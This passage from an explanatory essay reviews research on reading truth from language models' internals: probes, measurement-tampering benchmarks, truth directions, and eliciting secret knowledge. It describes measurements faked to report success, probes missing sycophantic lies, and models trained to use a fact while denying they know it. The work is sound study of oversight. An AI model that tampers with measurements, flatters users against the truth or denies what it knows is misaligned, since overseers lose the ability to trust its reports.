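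Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed whatever the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer on the kind of questions it was trained on. This rule doesn't require any of Bob's answers, so people could apply it when they can't check the hard cases.

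This result is encouraging, because the probes could have learned the wrong variable and mostly didn't. But the models had seen a lot of accurate text before the experiment, and they needed the truth to answer as Alice. The wrong variable was also the models' own output. A model that people have long rewarded for convincing them may represent their judgement much more prominently than these models represented Bob's.

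In a second set of tests, the competing variable had that kind of advantage. For *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four data sets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether something happened. One is a Python version of the vault, in which a program stores a "diamond" object in a list, and a protector and a robber each run some code. Three measurements then check the list's contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". A robber can take the diamond and leave a hard rock, which passes the hardness check, while other code makes the remaining two measurements report success.

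The training data for the vault had 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted examples, all three measurements were positive although the diamond was gone. Roger and colleagues trained models to predict the measurements, then looked for ways to tell real successes from fake ones without using the true labels. They scored each method by how often it ranked a real success above a fake one.

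Labels from the trusted examples were often not enough. On stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit, probes trained only on trusted examples ranked the fakes *above* the real successes more often than not. Better methods used additional clues. One assumed that clumsy tampering makes the measurements disagree, and trained a probe to detect whatever distinguishes those cases from trusted ones. It gave the best results on the stories, but did much worse than a probe trained with the true labels, which was almost perfect. Four methods clearly beat the simple ones on the vault. None of the special methods helped on the most realistic set, where the task is to tell whether a program that passes its tests is correct.

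### How far does a truth probe carry over?

Later studies have mostly examined language models' internal "truth directions", which separate true statements from false ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied the number of steps needed to check a statement. Probes trained on simple facts, such as which country a city is in, also worked on negated statements and pairs of facts when applied to a suitable layer. In some early layers, the probes got negated statements almost exactly backwards, probably because they had learned something closer to "this sentence pairs a city with its country" than to "this is true".

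The probes failed when checking a statement required counting. A probe trained on statements about two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on statements such as "exactly two of these five cities are in Germany". A probe trained directly on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the information was present, but training on the easier statements had found a different direction. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic with one or two operations did poorly on problems with three. The models were small (2 to 9 billion parameters), and the harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

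Probes may carry over better in larger models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones, using six topics. They worked on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes on a 7-billion-parameter model carried over poorly from one task to another. Part of that failure may be due to using the model's last layer in the main tests, since Mallen and colleagues had found later layers less dependable.

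Large models also have this problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) studied Llama-3.3-70B and found that probes carried over well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. This failure is worrying because the user's judgement differs from the truth in these cases. A probe trained on all the types together worked for all of them, so a common direction does exist. Finding it required labelled examples of sycophantic lies, which people can collect only when they know that the model is lying. Probes also carried over between sycophancy and the other types much better in base models than in chat models, which suggests that the training that turns a base model into a chat model is partly responsible.

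Researchers can sometimes uncover hidden information better through a model's output than by reading its internal variables. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. The most effective techniques involved writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. This works when the model can put the fact into words and the researchers can recognise it, so it helps less with facts that people have no words for.

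### Chess concepts without names

AlphaZero offers real examples of such facts. It learned chess only by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal values for vectors that distinguish the lines of play it prefers from those it rejects. They kept the vectors that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, as candidates for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. They also required that a second network could learn each concept from example positions.

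Four grandmasters then solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles. Their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points. Each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles across the three phases, so if each phase had the same number, a gain of 6 points is about one extra puzzle solved and a gain of 42 points is about five. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Still, all four improved, and grandmasters have little left to learn from ordinary exercises.

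A list of concepts drawn up before training would have left these out, because nobody had named them. The study also suggests that people can acquire some of a machine's concepts, so a mismatch need not be permanent. But Schut and colleagues had selected concepts that were teachable, so the study doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts can't be taught.

Here the machine supplied the correct answers and people had to work out the concept from examples, which reversed the usual roles. The same ambiguity arises as with the unit in the vault. A grandmaster who chose the right move in a new puzzle might have understood why the move was strong, or might have learned to predict what AlphaZero would play.
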